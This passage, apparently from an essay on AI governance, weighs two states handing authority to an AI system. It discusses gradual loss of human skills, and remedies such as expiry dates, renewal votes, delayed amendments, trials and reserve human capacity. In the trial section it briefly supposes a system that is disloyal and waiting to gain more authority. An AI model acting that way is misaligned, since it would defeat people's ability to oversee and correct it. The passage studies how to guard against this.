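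Holden Karnofsky argued that AI might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that his case for this was weak because it was "pretty hand-wavy" and no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies such a report, but a forecast over billions of years remains very hard to test. A bad mandate would harm A and B much sooner. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but a 45% chance of outlasting an 80-year life.

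People may also keep the right to revoke a mandate but lose the practical ability to do so. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over the systems societies depend on. This could happen through ordinary incentives, without anyone seizing power or any AI being openly hostile.

Suppose B's waterworks stop training engineers because C's system does the work better, and 10% of the remaining engineers leave each year. About 35% would be left after ten years and 12% after twenty. B could still vote to end the delegation, but its water supply might fail the next day. Its ministers would know this, so they would probably never call the vote.

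*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. A country where most people had lost their jobs might instead elect a government that stopped buying AI, and a serious failure could persuade B to rehire its engineers. But people would have to notice their loss of influence while they could still reverse it, and a system that works well gives them few warnings.

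People would also lose their skills under a joint institution or with treaty-following agents, because machines would still do the repairs. The loss of skills is therefore more an argument against relying on AI in general than against delegated authority. But under the other arrangements, officials would keep some practice in deciding which repairs to make.

### What the remedies cost in assurance

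A and B can protect their ability to correct or leave the arrangement in several ways, most of which make it less certain that the arrangement will last.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs in assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | No mistake outlasts the term | Each state must plan for the other's conduct afterwards |
| Delayed amendment | Corrections are possible, with warning | Little, if the delay is long enough to prepare a defence |
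| Renewal vote | People regularly review the mandate | Either state can threaten to withhold its vote |
| Trial in a narrow field | Early mistakes do limited harm | Rivalry continues everywhere else |
| Human capacity in reserve | People can take the work back | Each state may suspect that the other plans to leave |

An expiry date is the surest protection against a flawed mandate, provided that the system actually stops, but it also ends the assurance that the mandate provides. At the same discount factor, the years after a five-year mandate make up 59% of the value of A's future, compared with 35% for the years after a ten-year mandate. A state that expected to be much weaker after the expiry date would also have a reason to attack first as the date approached.

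Renewal votes reduce this problem if they come several years before the term ends. Their effect depends on the rule for when the states disagree. If the mandate lapses unless both renew it, B can demand concessions in return for its vote. If it continues unless both reject it, A can preserve a mistake that benefits it by refusing to reject the mandate. A compromise would let either state end the delegation alone, but only after long notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the danger of short notice. Members can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

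Delayed amendments are probably the best compromise. Suppose both states must sign a change, or a tribunal must approve it, and it takes effect two years later. B would then have time to strengthen its defences against a change it feared, and if a mistake made B lose 1 unit a year, its total loss would be 1.9 units instead of 10. Urgent corrections would need a faster route, open only if the state that the change exposed had agreed to it. Even restrictions on the system should need this consent to take effect at once, because a restriction could ban the system from defending B's grid.

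A trial would give A and B evidence before they gave up much authority. They could start with patches that an engineer can undo, then add bank payments, and leave disputes between the two countries until last. If the system made 3,000 similar decisions without a serious error, they could be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors was below about 1 in 1,000. But a clean record would be weak evidence of how the system would act in a war, or of whether it was disloyal and waiting for more authority.

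Keeping people ready to take over from the system costs more than assurance. A and B could each employ enough engineers to run essential services at a basic level, and rehearse by switching off the system in one region at a time. If they told each other the dates, each would be less likely to mistake the other's drill for preparations to leave or attack. If B found in a drill that it could run only half its waterworks by hand, it would need to train more engineers before it could safely give notice.
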